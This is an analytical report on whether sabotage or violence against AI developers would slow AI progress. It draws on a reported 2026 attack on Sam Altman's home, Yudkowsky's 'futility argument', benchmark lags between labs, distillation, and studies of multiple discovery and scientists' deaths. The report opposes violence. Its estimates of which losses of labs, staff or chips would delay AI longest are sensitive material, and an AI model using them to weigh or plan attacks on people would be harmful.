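# Would sabotage slow AI? Redundancy of researchers, computing power and knowledge

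## What is the futility argument?

The futility argument is that attacks on AI developers would barely change the technology's progress because of redundancy, meaning that others could carry on the work if one person, firm or site dropped out. The argument comes from a debate among people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Critics have long asked them why, if they believe this, they do not turn to sabotage, meaning deliberate damage or disruption meant to slow AI development. One reply is that sabotage is wrong. The futility argument is a separate, factual reply, that sabotage would not achieve its aim whether or not it is wrong.

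Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. It set a gate on fire but injured nobody. Federal prosecutors allege that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had come to kill Altman, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police found him with a document that argued against AI and called for the killing of AI executives, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). In it he wrote of "our impending extinction", according to court papers cited in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

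He faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and pleaded not guilty to all eight on 5 May, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. A state judge refused him bail. His lawyer says he was in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. On 8 July 2026 the court set his preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

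Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers to warn of extinction from AI, responded to the attack with a long essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Most of it argues for an international ban on superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human. The middle section contains the fullest statement of the futility argument so far, but readers need some knowledge of how companies build AI to follow it.

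### How companies make frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given date. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are set by code rather than by hand. Yudkowsky describes people writing a fairly small piece of code that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the result talks like a person. To train a language model, the code does roughly the following. It feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Further training then turns the raw model into one that follows instructions, writes software or works through a problem.

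All this takes compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A large training run can occupy many thousands of these chips for months. Serving the finished model to customers also takes compute, as do the smaller experiments researchers use to decide what to try in the next large run. AI development also depends on the researchers themselves and the methods they use. Some methods are published, some are company secrets, and some are tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as how to keep a long training run going through hardware failures. Money from investors and customers pays for these inputs.

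The futility argument depends on how easily researchers, computing power and knowledge can move between firms. A researcher can change employer within weeks. Chips that one firm does not want can go to another, and once a method is published, every competitor has it. Even a finished model can outlast its maker if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Tacit knowledge is harder to transfer because it moves mainly with the people who have it.

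### Yudkowsky's argument, step by step

Yudkowsky first argues that a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every other, so closing a company in one place protects nobody. He then goes through the parts of the industry and asks what would happen if each one dropped out.

He begins with the executives. If the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, decided that the work was too dangerous and tried to shut the laboratory down, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders decided the same and closed all of the company's AI research, the researchers would leave and work for other companies.

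Yudkowsky points to the chip company Nvidia's market value, $4.5 trillion when he wrote, as a sign that customers want more AI chips than the company can sell. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its share of the chips, and about as much compute would go into AI as before. This holds for the loss of a buyer, but if the number of working chips fell, the effect would depend on how closely AI progress follows compute.

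Finally, Yudkowsky argues that no researcher holds an indispensable secret. If the person about to find the next piece of the puzzle choked on a chicken bone, he writes, somebody else would find "a different puzzle piece a few months later". The word "different" makes this claim easier to defend than it first looks. It requires only that there are several ways forward at any time and enough people trying them, not that someone else makes the lost discovery on schedule.

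In these examples, a chief executive tries to shut down his own laboratory, a researcher dies by accident, and a government closes one firm. None of these events damages or frightens the rest of the industry. An attack could also frighten people or break equipment, so Yudkowsky needs to give more support for extending his argument from these cases to sabotage. His argument also applies just as well to a lawful ban on data centres in a single country, as he concludes himself.

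Yudkowsky also argues that partial success in stopping AI research would not bring partial benefit. In many other causes it does, as when closing one coal plant slightly reduces warming. But shutting down 5% of AI research today, he says, would not save 5% of the lives at stake, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He adds that it would not lengthen the time left by 5% either, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it.

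Suppose a capability is five years away and the speed of research is proportional to the number of researchers. With 5% fewer researchers, the work would take 5.3% longer (1/0.95), or about three months. If researchers also get in each other's way and duplicate each other's work, so that speed grows only with the square root of their number, the same loss would add 2.6%, or about seven weeks. The square root is illustrative rather than measured, and both calculations assume that researchers are interchangeable and that nobody replaces the missing ones.

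The 5% point combines two separate ideas. The first is that the harm comes all at once when AI crosses a threshold, so a partial slowdown prevents none of it. This depends on Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence, which many AI researchers reject. The second is that the slowdown would be small, which someone who thinks AI is harmless can accept as readily as he does. Yudkowsky also concedes some delay, both here and in the "few months" of the puzzle example. Whether a short delay would be worth anything is a separate dispute.

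In one analogy, Yudkowsky writes that a parent who kills puppies does not cure a child's cancer, however desperate the parent is. One commenter objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas an AI executive has some real influence on AI, and that an attacker probably infers from that influence that an attack would gain time. The objection seems right. A defender of the futility argument must therefore show that people who do contribute to AI progress can be replaced quickly, not only that desperation fails to make an act useful. Yudkowsky supports this claim with plausible mechanisms but hardly any data.

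### The premises and the evidence for them

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Others can do the work. The skills and ideas are not confined to the person, firm or site that drops out.
2. They have the means, above all compute and money.
3. They are close behind.
4. They will carry on, because they still want to and nobody stops them.

Therefore the loss of any one person, firm or site would delay frontier AI only a little.

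The conclusion that sabotage would not slow AI depends on all four premises. Rivals with skilled researchers but no chips could not replace a sabotaged lab, and rivals with both might still be years behind. Close rivals might become discouraged, or their governments might stop them.

Premise 3 quantifies the conclusion by linking lag and delay, which are easy to confuse. Lag is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Delay is how much later a given level of AI capability arrives because of a disruption. Suppose the leader would have reached some level in January and its nearest rival is six months behind. If the leader vanished, the rival would still reach that level in July, so the delay would be six months.

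That calculation assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader, which is doubtful. Followers learn from a leader's papers and products, so without them the rival might arrive after July. But the rival could also hire the leader's staff and buy the chips the leader would have bought, and arrive sooner. The lag is therefore a first estimate of the delay, which could turn out longer or shorter.

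Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises:

| Evidence | Premises | What would count against the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The number of frontier developers and the lag between them | 1, 3 | One developer years ahead of all the rest |
| Scientific fields after the loss of leading people | 1 | Fields that stall for years |
| Estimates of how AI progress depends on compute | 2 | Long delays from modest shortfalls |
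| Armed groups after leadership decapitation, the killing or capture of a leader | 1, 4 | Groups that usually collapse |
| Nuclear programmes after states attacked their scientists and plants | 1, 2, 4 | Programmes that ended or lost many years |
| Industries after fires, earthquakes and other damage | 2 | Output that stays low long afterwards |

Only the first and third rows are about AI. The others are analogies, and their value depends on how closely an AI company resembles a laboratory, a militia or a factory. The April attack is not evidence either way, because it burned a gate and took nobody away from work, so there was no lost work for OpenAI's rivals to make up.

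### Other versions of the argument

The futility argument predates the attack. On LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, someone had already asked why violence against AI laboratories, including coordinated cyberattacks, was a taboo subject when it seemed to follow from the beliefs of people like Yudkowsky. One participant replied that the case for violence was at least coherent as a hypothetical, though they had never met anyone who made it sincerely. They said Yudkowsky denied its factual premise, that violence would prevent progress.

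Most of the other replies did not mention replaceability. Some said that people who think their own case is an exception to the rule against violence are nearly always mistaken. Others pointed out that planning violence is itself a crime. One participant rejected the futility argument but still opposed violence. That person expected attacks to slow AI research by driving it underground, but also to make an uncoordinated race to superintelligence almost certain.

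*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay posted before the April attack, lists eighteen considerations, two of which are versions of the futility argument. Under "network resilience", it argues premises 1 and 2, saying that AI development spans several continents, thousands of researchers and trillions in resources, so attacks on individuals would move talent and capital to safer places without changing the direction of development. The second consideration supports premise 4. It says that states see AI as a matter of national survival and markets see it as the next great transformation, and that intimidation is unlikely to outweigh either motive. Yudkowsky says less about motive, mentioning only the fame and fortune that researchers seek. But the essay lacks premise 3, because it gives no estimate like his "few months", and thousands of researchers on several continents could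 still be years behind the leader.

A commenter asked why the essay considered only harm to researchers and not to the infrastructure they depend on. The two do need separate treatment, because evidence that people are replaceable does not show that machines are.

Another commenter argued that errors in essays against terrorism tend to survive, because people who favour terrorism are unlikely to correct them publicly. The essay's author agreed, and said they had left out the best case for the other side for fear that readers would quote it out of context. That caution is understandable, but it means that the futility argument has had less scrutiny from opponents than most claims of its importance, so agreement among AI safety writers is weak evidence that it is true.

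After the attack, other advocates of AI safety condemned it, and some repeated that violence could not realistically stop AI. They tended to give this point a single sentence before turning to the political harms of violence, such as lost public sympathy and government crackdowns on dissent.

### Three claims that often run together

Essays of this kind usually combine three claims: that attacks would barely delay AI, that they would harm the cause they were meant to serve, and that they are morally wrong.

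None of the three claims follows from another. The LessWrong participant who expected research to go underground accepted the second and denied the first. An attack that nobody noticed could be useless and have no political effect. Most people who think it wrong to burn down an occupied house would still think so if the fire had delayed a product launch. Yudkowsky separates the claims more carefully than most. He grants that a moral reply would leave some readers unconvinced, and he chooses "It would not work" because it answers everyone, whatever their morals.

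Even he connects the first two at one point, when he cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often than violent ones. Those statistics measure whether a movement wins over the public or a government, not whether a laboratory falls behind when it loses a researcher. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed research on protest gave an 80% probability that violent protests do not work, but only 40% that they backfire. Another commenter replied that such research suffers from publication bias, since few scholars want to publish a paper in favour of violence. Their exchange is about persuasion, and settling it would not show how replaceable AI researchers are.

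The rest of this report examines only the first claim. Evidence that a disruption had set a field back by ten years would count against that claim but would not affect the other two.

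## How many organisations could carry on if one stopped, and how far behind are they?

Two premises of the futility argument are that other developers can do the work and that they are close behind. Both can be checked directly, because several organisations test the leading AI models and publish the scores.

### Developers at the frontier

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their developers, combines nine sets of tasks covering office work, programming, science and general knowledge into one Intelligence Index. The table shows four developers' best scores on 27 October 2026, when the company introduced the current version of the index, and on 17 November, after a round of new releases (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

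| Developer | Country | 27 October 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | above 62 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | US | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | US | 50 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Moonshot AI | China | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | no newer model |

Other rankings put the same companies in a different order. On Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google led in the week of 16 to 22 November with 1,527 points. Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth with 1,511 and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488. Arena points work like chess ratings, so Google's 39-point lead over Kimi K3 means that voters prefer Google's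 answer about 56% of the time.

OpenAI came first on a third ranking, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. Three rankings therefore had three different leaders in a single month. This is good evidence that no one firm has a monopoly on the necessary skill.

A wider count gives seven to about ten organisations, depending on how far behind the leader one is willing to go. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked seven laboratories in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (which makes the Grok models), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Five are American and two are Chinese. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Amazon have recent models somewhat further back. Positions change fast. Google rose from seventh to third by mid-November, although Artificial Analysis had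 changed its tests in between.

For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two laboratories led the index. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 points on the version then in use, but by 17 July six laboratories did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). A frontier model takes months to build, so the other four laboratories must already have been well into building theirs in early June. A count of released models therefore misses developers that are close to releasing one.

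Sources disagree about whether China has caught up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the gap between American and Chinese models effectively closed and says the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. It relies on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, where Anthropic had 1,503 points and Alibaba 1,449 in March 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one scale, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch's figure is more relevant to the futility argument, which concerns the hardest things AI can do, because Arena voters mostly judge everyday answers, where good models are hard to tell apart.

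### How to measure a lag

A lag in index points means little to most people, so analysts convert it into time. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) did this for open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He measured the lag as the time between the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model reached a given score and the day on which the weights of an open model with that score became public.

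Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi by 3 December, so its lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag at release has shown no clear trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026.

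These comparisons need a common scale, since old and new models rarely take the same tests. Examiners in schools have the same problem when pupils sit papers of different difficulty, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* adapts their solution, item response theory. In its basic form it assumes that

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 0.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, fits all these numbers at once to a large table of results. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if each shares tests with other models.

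On the resulting scale, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. If that still held, the best closed models could do tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could (2 to the power 8/5).

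The lag of any one model is quite uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, it would have matched a level that OpenAI's GPT-5 passed more than eight months earlier, in August 2025. At the top, it would have equalled GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later. Other models' ranges are about as wide and also extend further above the score than below it, so some of the error is probably common to all the models and cancels out when they are compared.

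The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. On the previous version of the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 and came fourth among all models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On the new version it scored 46, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new version. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, only to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Artificial Analysis also added new kinds of task, so privacy may not explain all of the wider gap in its index, but the two results together suggest that public tests understate the lag.

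Comparisons across several years have a further weakness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made. A test that all current models pass cannot show how much they differ on harder work.

### What a lag implies if the leader stops

The lag between the leader and the next developer is a first estimate of the delay. If the leader vanished, the frontier would fall back by at most that lag, provided that the next developer does not depend on the leader. The delay could be shorter if rivals gained the leader's staff and chips, or if a rival had a better model than the one it has released.

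In the scores above, no model had publicly scored more than 58 by 27 October. By 17 November OpenAI had one at 62, behind only Anthropic, so OpenAI was at most three weeks behind. If a court had ordered Anthropic to close that day, the best model left on the market would have been about as good as the best one available at some point in the previous three weeks.

The three-week figure favours the futility argument, because OpenAI had just released a model and still had not reached Anthropic's level. The gap was longer in a case where a rival did catch up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and it scored 60 on the index used at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point about a month later, but it trailed by 47 to 50 on a revised index that Artificial Analysis published in September. The first rival model to pass Fable 5 on the revised index was GPT-6 Astra, with 53.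 Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* dates its release to 3 September, 86 days after Fable 5's. So without Anthropic, a model at Fable 5's level would have arrived about three months later, if OpenAI had worked at the same pace.

The rule also applies to groups of developers. If every company that keeps its weights private had stopped on 3 December, the frontier would have fallen back by 93 days, which is Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on Raschka's measure, and probably by more on private tests. If the United States had banned frontier development, Epoch's average implies a setback of about seven months. These figures are less reliable for larger groups, because the remaining developers are the ones most likely to have depended on those that stopped.

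### Do followers depend on the leader?

A follower can depend on a leader by training on the outputs of the leader's models, which is called distillation. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Learning from a worked solution takes much less trial and error than working out how to solve a hard problem. Companies openly use distillation to make small versions of their own large models, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

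*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. It is hard to believe that Moonshot built Kimi K3 mostly this way, because Fable 5 had been public for 37 days when Kimi K3 launched on 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3's size at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot can hardly have done most of the training for a model that large in 37 days. Distillation could still have helped in the last stage of training, which is shorter and does much to determine how well a model carries out tasks.

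Kimi K3 also did better than its supposed teacher on some tests. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published, it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, by scaling01's count. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, it also debuted in first place on an Arena leaderboard for web development, where developers pick the better of two models' work. A company that only copied would rarely achieve this, so Moonshot must have considerable skill of its own.

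Some borrowing still seems likely. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing causes that include export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. If cutting off access to American models would widen the gap, Chinese developers must be gaining something from them. But nobody has separated the effect of distillation from that of the chip shortage, so the nine-month figure does not measure how much they gain.

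Followers also save effort because leaders make the expensive mistakes first. In Epoch's data, Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 five months later with less than a hundredth of the estimated training compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the two companies may have used their compute with very different efficiency. Still, a gap that large suggests that matching a known level takes much less compute than reaching it first. If the leader disappeared, the next developer would have to start using the extra compute needed to reach new levels.

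Dependence therefore weakens the rule more for some developers than for others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a large research programme, and each led at least one ranking in November, so none of them can have been relying mainly on the others' work. The lags between those three are a fair guide to delay, but an open-weight developer's lag is less reliable. In the worst case, a developer with no ideas of its own would keep what it had already copied but advance no further, and its lag would not indicate when the next level would arrive.

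### How knowledge spreads

AI knowledge also spreads through published papers, the oldest route, and through open weights. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying nearly all current language models, and OpenAI and other companies built on it. Open weights share more than a paper can, because they contain the result of the training and not just a description of it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with further training. Kimi K3's weights are public, so another company with enough chips could train them further too.

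Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and many AI companies are in California, where the law makes agreements not to work for a competitor almost entirely unenforceable. Meta, for example, founded a new laboratory in summer 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed that April, and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. It scored 155.1 on Epoch's scale, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed two months before. Meta reached this point less than a year after it began rebuilding its team, but it had a great deal of money and compute, and few other firms could repeat this.

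Sometimes a second team works out the same knowledge independently, so nobody has to bring it from the first. The best-known example is the effort by other teams to match OpenAI's o1.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. It published graphs in which accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It kept the details of the method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from training on it.

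The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after the o1 preview. Alibaba followed that month and Google in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper explaining the method. The researchers had started with an ordinary language model, given it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers, repeating the process on a large scale. The model began to produce long chains of reasoning, in which it sometimes went back to correct itself, without being shown examples. R1's lag of 130 days on Raschka's measure is the time between the release of the o1 preview and that of R1.

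DeepSeek's main benefit from OpenAI was knowing that the approach worked. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and DeepSeek denied having copied OpenAI's reasoning examples to make R1. Even if OpenAI was right, DeepSeek could not copy the hidden reasoning, so it must have found much of the method itself. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that somebody else would find a puzzle piece within months. However, the other teams knew that the piece existed, and they would get no such hint if a researcher dropped out before making a discovery.

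Matching a score is also easier than matching a product. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this has changed with two models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

### Secrecy and private leads

Leading laboratories publish less than they used to. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 in 2020 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its report on GPT-4 in 2023 left out the size, the hardware, the training compute and the data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay for six months the release of papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. As a result, Epoch's data include estimates of training compute for most of the Chinese open-weight models but none for GPT-5.5, Claude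 Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Lags haven't clearly grown steadily as publication declined, as they should have if secrecy were working well. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. But *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* judges that Kimi K3 then brought open models closer to the state of the art than at any time since Llama 3 in 2024. Secrecy may slow followers without stopping them, or staff moves and distillation may make up for the missing papers.

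Secrecy also makes lags measured from public releases misleading. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. For example, Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising project called Q*, and later that the project had grown into the work behind o1. Counted from that first report, DeepSeek took about 14 months to catch up, rather than four. More recently, the training data of GPT-6 Astra end in April 2026, more than four months before its release, so OpenAI probably had some version of it during the summer.

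Unreleased models distort the comparison only if developers hold them back for different lengths of time. If the leader waits longer than its rivals, perhaps for safety tests or because it prefers to use its best model internally, the rivals are further behind than they appear from public releases, and the delay would be longer if the leader stopped. The rest of the world might not notice the loss, since it never had the model.

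A leader with a better private model could also use it to do research faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes watching for sudden accelerations on its capability scale. Suppose that two developers are three months apart and the leader's pace doubles for a year while the follower's stays the same. The leader makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower makes one, so the follower ends the year 15 months behind. Losing the leader would then cause a delay of 15 months, up from three at the start of the year. The delay would be shorter if the follower could buy access to the leader's models or had strong models of its own, as all the top companies do. So far, the public record shows laboratories bunching together in July 2026 and Google closing a large gap in the autumn. That would be unexpected if one firm were already pulling away, although the public record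 can't rule out a private lead.

### Could the knowledge be lost?

In a 1995 paper on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that humanity could forget how to make the bomb, even though the physics is in textbooks. They had interviewed American weapon designers, and argued that textbooks and even blueprints leave out much of what designers know. Designers acquire judgement by working on weapons, seeing test results and learning from older colleagues. If all such work stopped for long enough, this tacit knowledge would be lost as the people who had it died, and a later government would have to reinvent the weapon rather than copy it.

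Part of their evidence is that the countries that followed the United States still struggled to build a bomb. The American project took about three years, from 1942 to the first test in July 1945. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from its spies, but needed four years from the start of its full effort in August 1945. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked on the American project, needed almost six from its decision in January 1947. This comparison is only suggestive, because both countries had to produce nuclear material from scratch in economies that the war had damaged. A later American case better isolates the effect of losing skill. In the 2000s the government needed a warhead material, code-named Fogbank, that it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left, and it took years to learn to make the material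 again.

Parts of AI development also take the kind of judgement that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe, such as deciding which small experiments to trust before an expensive training run, or noticing early that a run is going wrong. Only a few teams have practice with the very largest runs.

Making another copy of an AI model requires only a download, whereas making another warhead requires a factory and skilled workers. If Moonshot closed tomorrow, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still work as well as it does now on thousands of other people's machines. Training code also preserves much of the developers' craft, because it records exactly which steps they took, though not always why. AI researchers who have lost a skill can practise on small experiments that take hours, an option that weapon designers lack when they cannot run tests.

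The argument about weapons does not apply to the closure of a single AI company, because the knowledge MacKenzie and Spinardi describe disappears only if everyone stops using it for decades. If the leading developer out of seven or ten closed, the others would still be using most of what its staff knew, and would lack only what the leader alone had worked out. For o1, DeepSeek took four months to find that missing knowledge, counting from the public release, or 14 months counting from the first report of the secret project.

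## What happens to research when leading people are lost?

DeepSeek was looking for a method it knew existed. The harder case is when a researcher dies or leaves before making a discovery. Sociologists and economists have studied this case by counting discoveries that several people made independently, and by tracking what happened to research after particular scientists died or lost their posts.

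### Discoveries made more than once

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases and concluded that an invention does not depend on any one inventor once the necessary knowledge exists. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264. He thought most discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too if the first publication had not stopped them. The historian John Hedley Brooke writes that Merton saw evidence for this in how much scientists worry about being first, since they must believe somebody is close behind.

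In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Lemley (2011) gives several reasons why different people invent the same thing at about the same time. Many inventors are trying to serve the same customers. When a part such as a battery suddenly becomes cheap or good enough, everyone can build the same devices with it. Most inventions are small steps from a shared starting point, and the laws of physics allow only a few solutions. AI companies are in much the same position because they want the same customers, buy similar chips and start from the same published methods.

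Merton thought that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) also argued that a discovery is inevitable only if enough people work on the problem, a condition that later writers often leave out. Historians know who solved a problem but rarely know how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many people are needed to make a solution likely. He warned that if a funding agency cut the number of teams to one to avoid duplication, the discovery might no longer be inevitable.

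Critics have long objected that the lists count near-duplicates as the same discovery. INSEAD Knowledge describes decades of sometimes fierce debate over where to draw the line. *Edison's Electric Light*, a history that *Progression of the Inevitable* cites, names 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison. They and Edison invented the same thing if it is any lamp that glows when current heats a filament, but not if it is a lamp with Edison's long-lasting bamboo filament. The broader description is enough for the futility argument, since a rival laboratory needs only a method that works as well as the lost one. But a list that treats a poor version and a good version as one discovery doesn't show the years between them.

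In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) used citation data on more than 40 million papers instead of handmade lists. They identified 12,564 influential papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the old. They treated papers that had displaced the same predecessor as versions of one discovery. Merton's model assumed that every discovery has the same expected number of discoverers and that only luck makes the actual numbers differ. Li and colleagues found much more uneven numbers, with a few discoveries having a great many discoverers.

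Li and colleagues' method has a version of the old weakness, because two papers can supersede the same predecessor without containing the same idea. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the underlying citation measure altogether, on the grounds that citation patterns cannot reveal a breakthrough. Li and colleagues also count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent discoverers of DNA's double helix, which is doubtful because Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data. The uneven pattern itself is better supported, since it also appears in Merton's list and in a database of protein structures.

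### How likely is a second discoverer?

Lists of discoveries that several people made independently cannot show how common such discoveries are, because nobody compiles a matching list of discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that start from a whole body of research instead. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5%. A later study of structural biology had an almost complete record of the field, because biologists deposit the structures they solve in a shared database before publication. It found that more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of the proteins.

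Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long an abandoned idea would wait for somebody else. If the chance of rediscovery is p each year, the chance that nobody has found the idea after n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 to 3%, the chance that the idea is still undiscovered after 20 years is 54 to 67%. Promising ideas are more likely to be found because they attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of structures had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If p is 10% for an important idea, the chance that it is still undiscovered after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but that the branches and twigs are not. Redundancy is lowest for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them.

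Even at 10% a year, the chance of rediscovery takes between six and seven years to reach one half, far longer than Yudkowsky's "few months". To reach one half in six months, the annual chance p would have to be 75%. Rivals matched o1 at least that quickly, but several well-funded teams were trying to do so. Other researchers would make a missing discovery within months only if many teams were already working on the same problem.

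Yudkowsky, however, expects somebody to find a different piece of the puzzle rather than the missing one. Clancy describes two periods in which politics separated groups of scientists, and both fit that expectation. When the First World War began, the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the subjects of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed areas that Americans hardly touched. After it ended, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years found that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. In both periods, each side kept making discoveries without the other's, but neither case shows that these discoveries came as quickly as they would have if the two sides had worked together.

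### After a scientist or inventor dies

A scientist's death that is unrelated to the state of the field provides a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that lets them compare affected and unaffected groups. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined the sudden deaths of 112 eminent American life scientists between 1979 and 2003. It compared their co-authors, an average of 47 per scientist, with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had not died. After a death, the co-authors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

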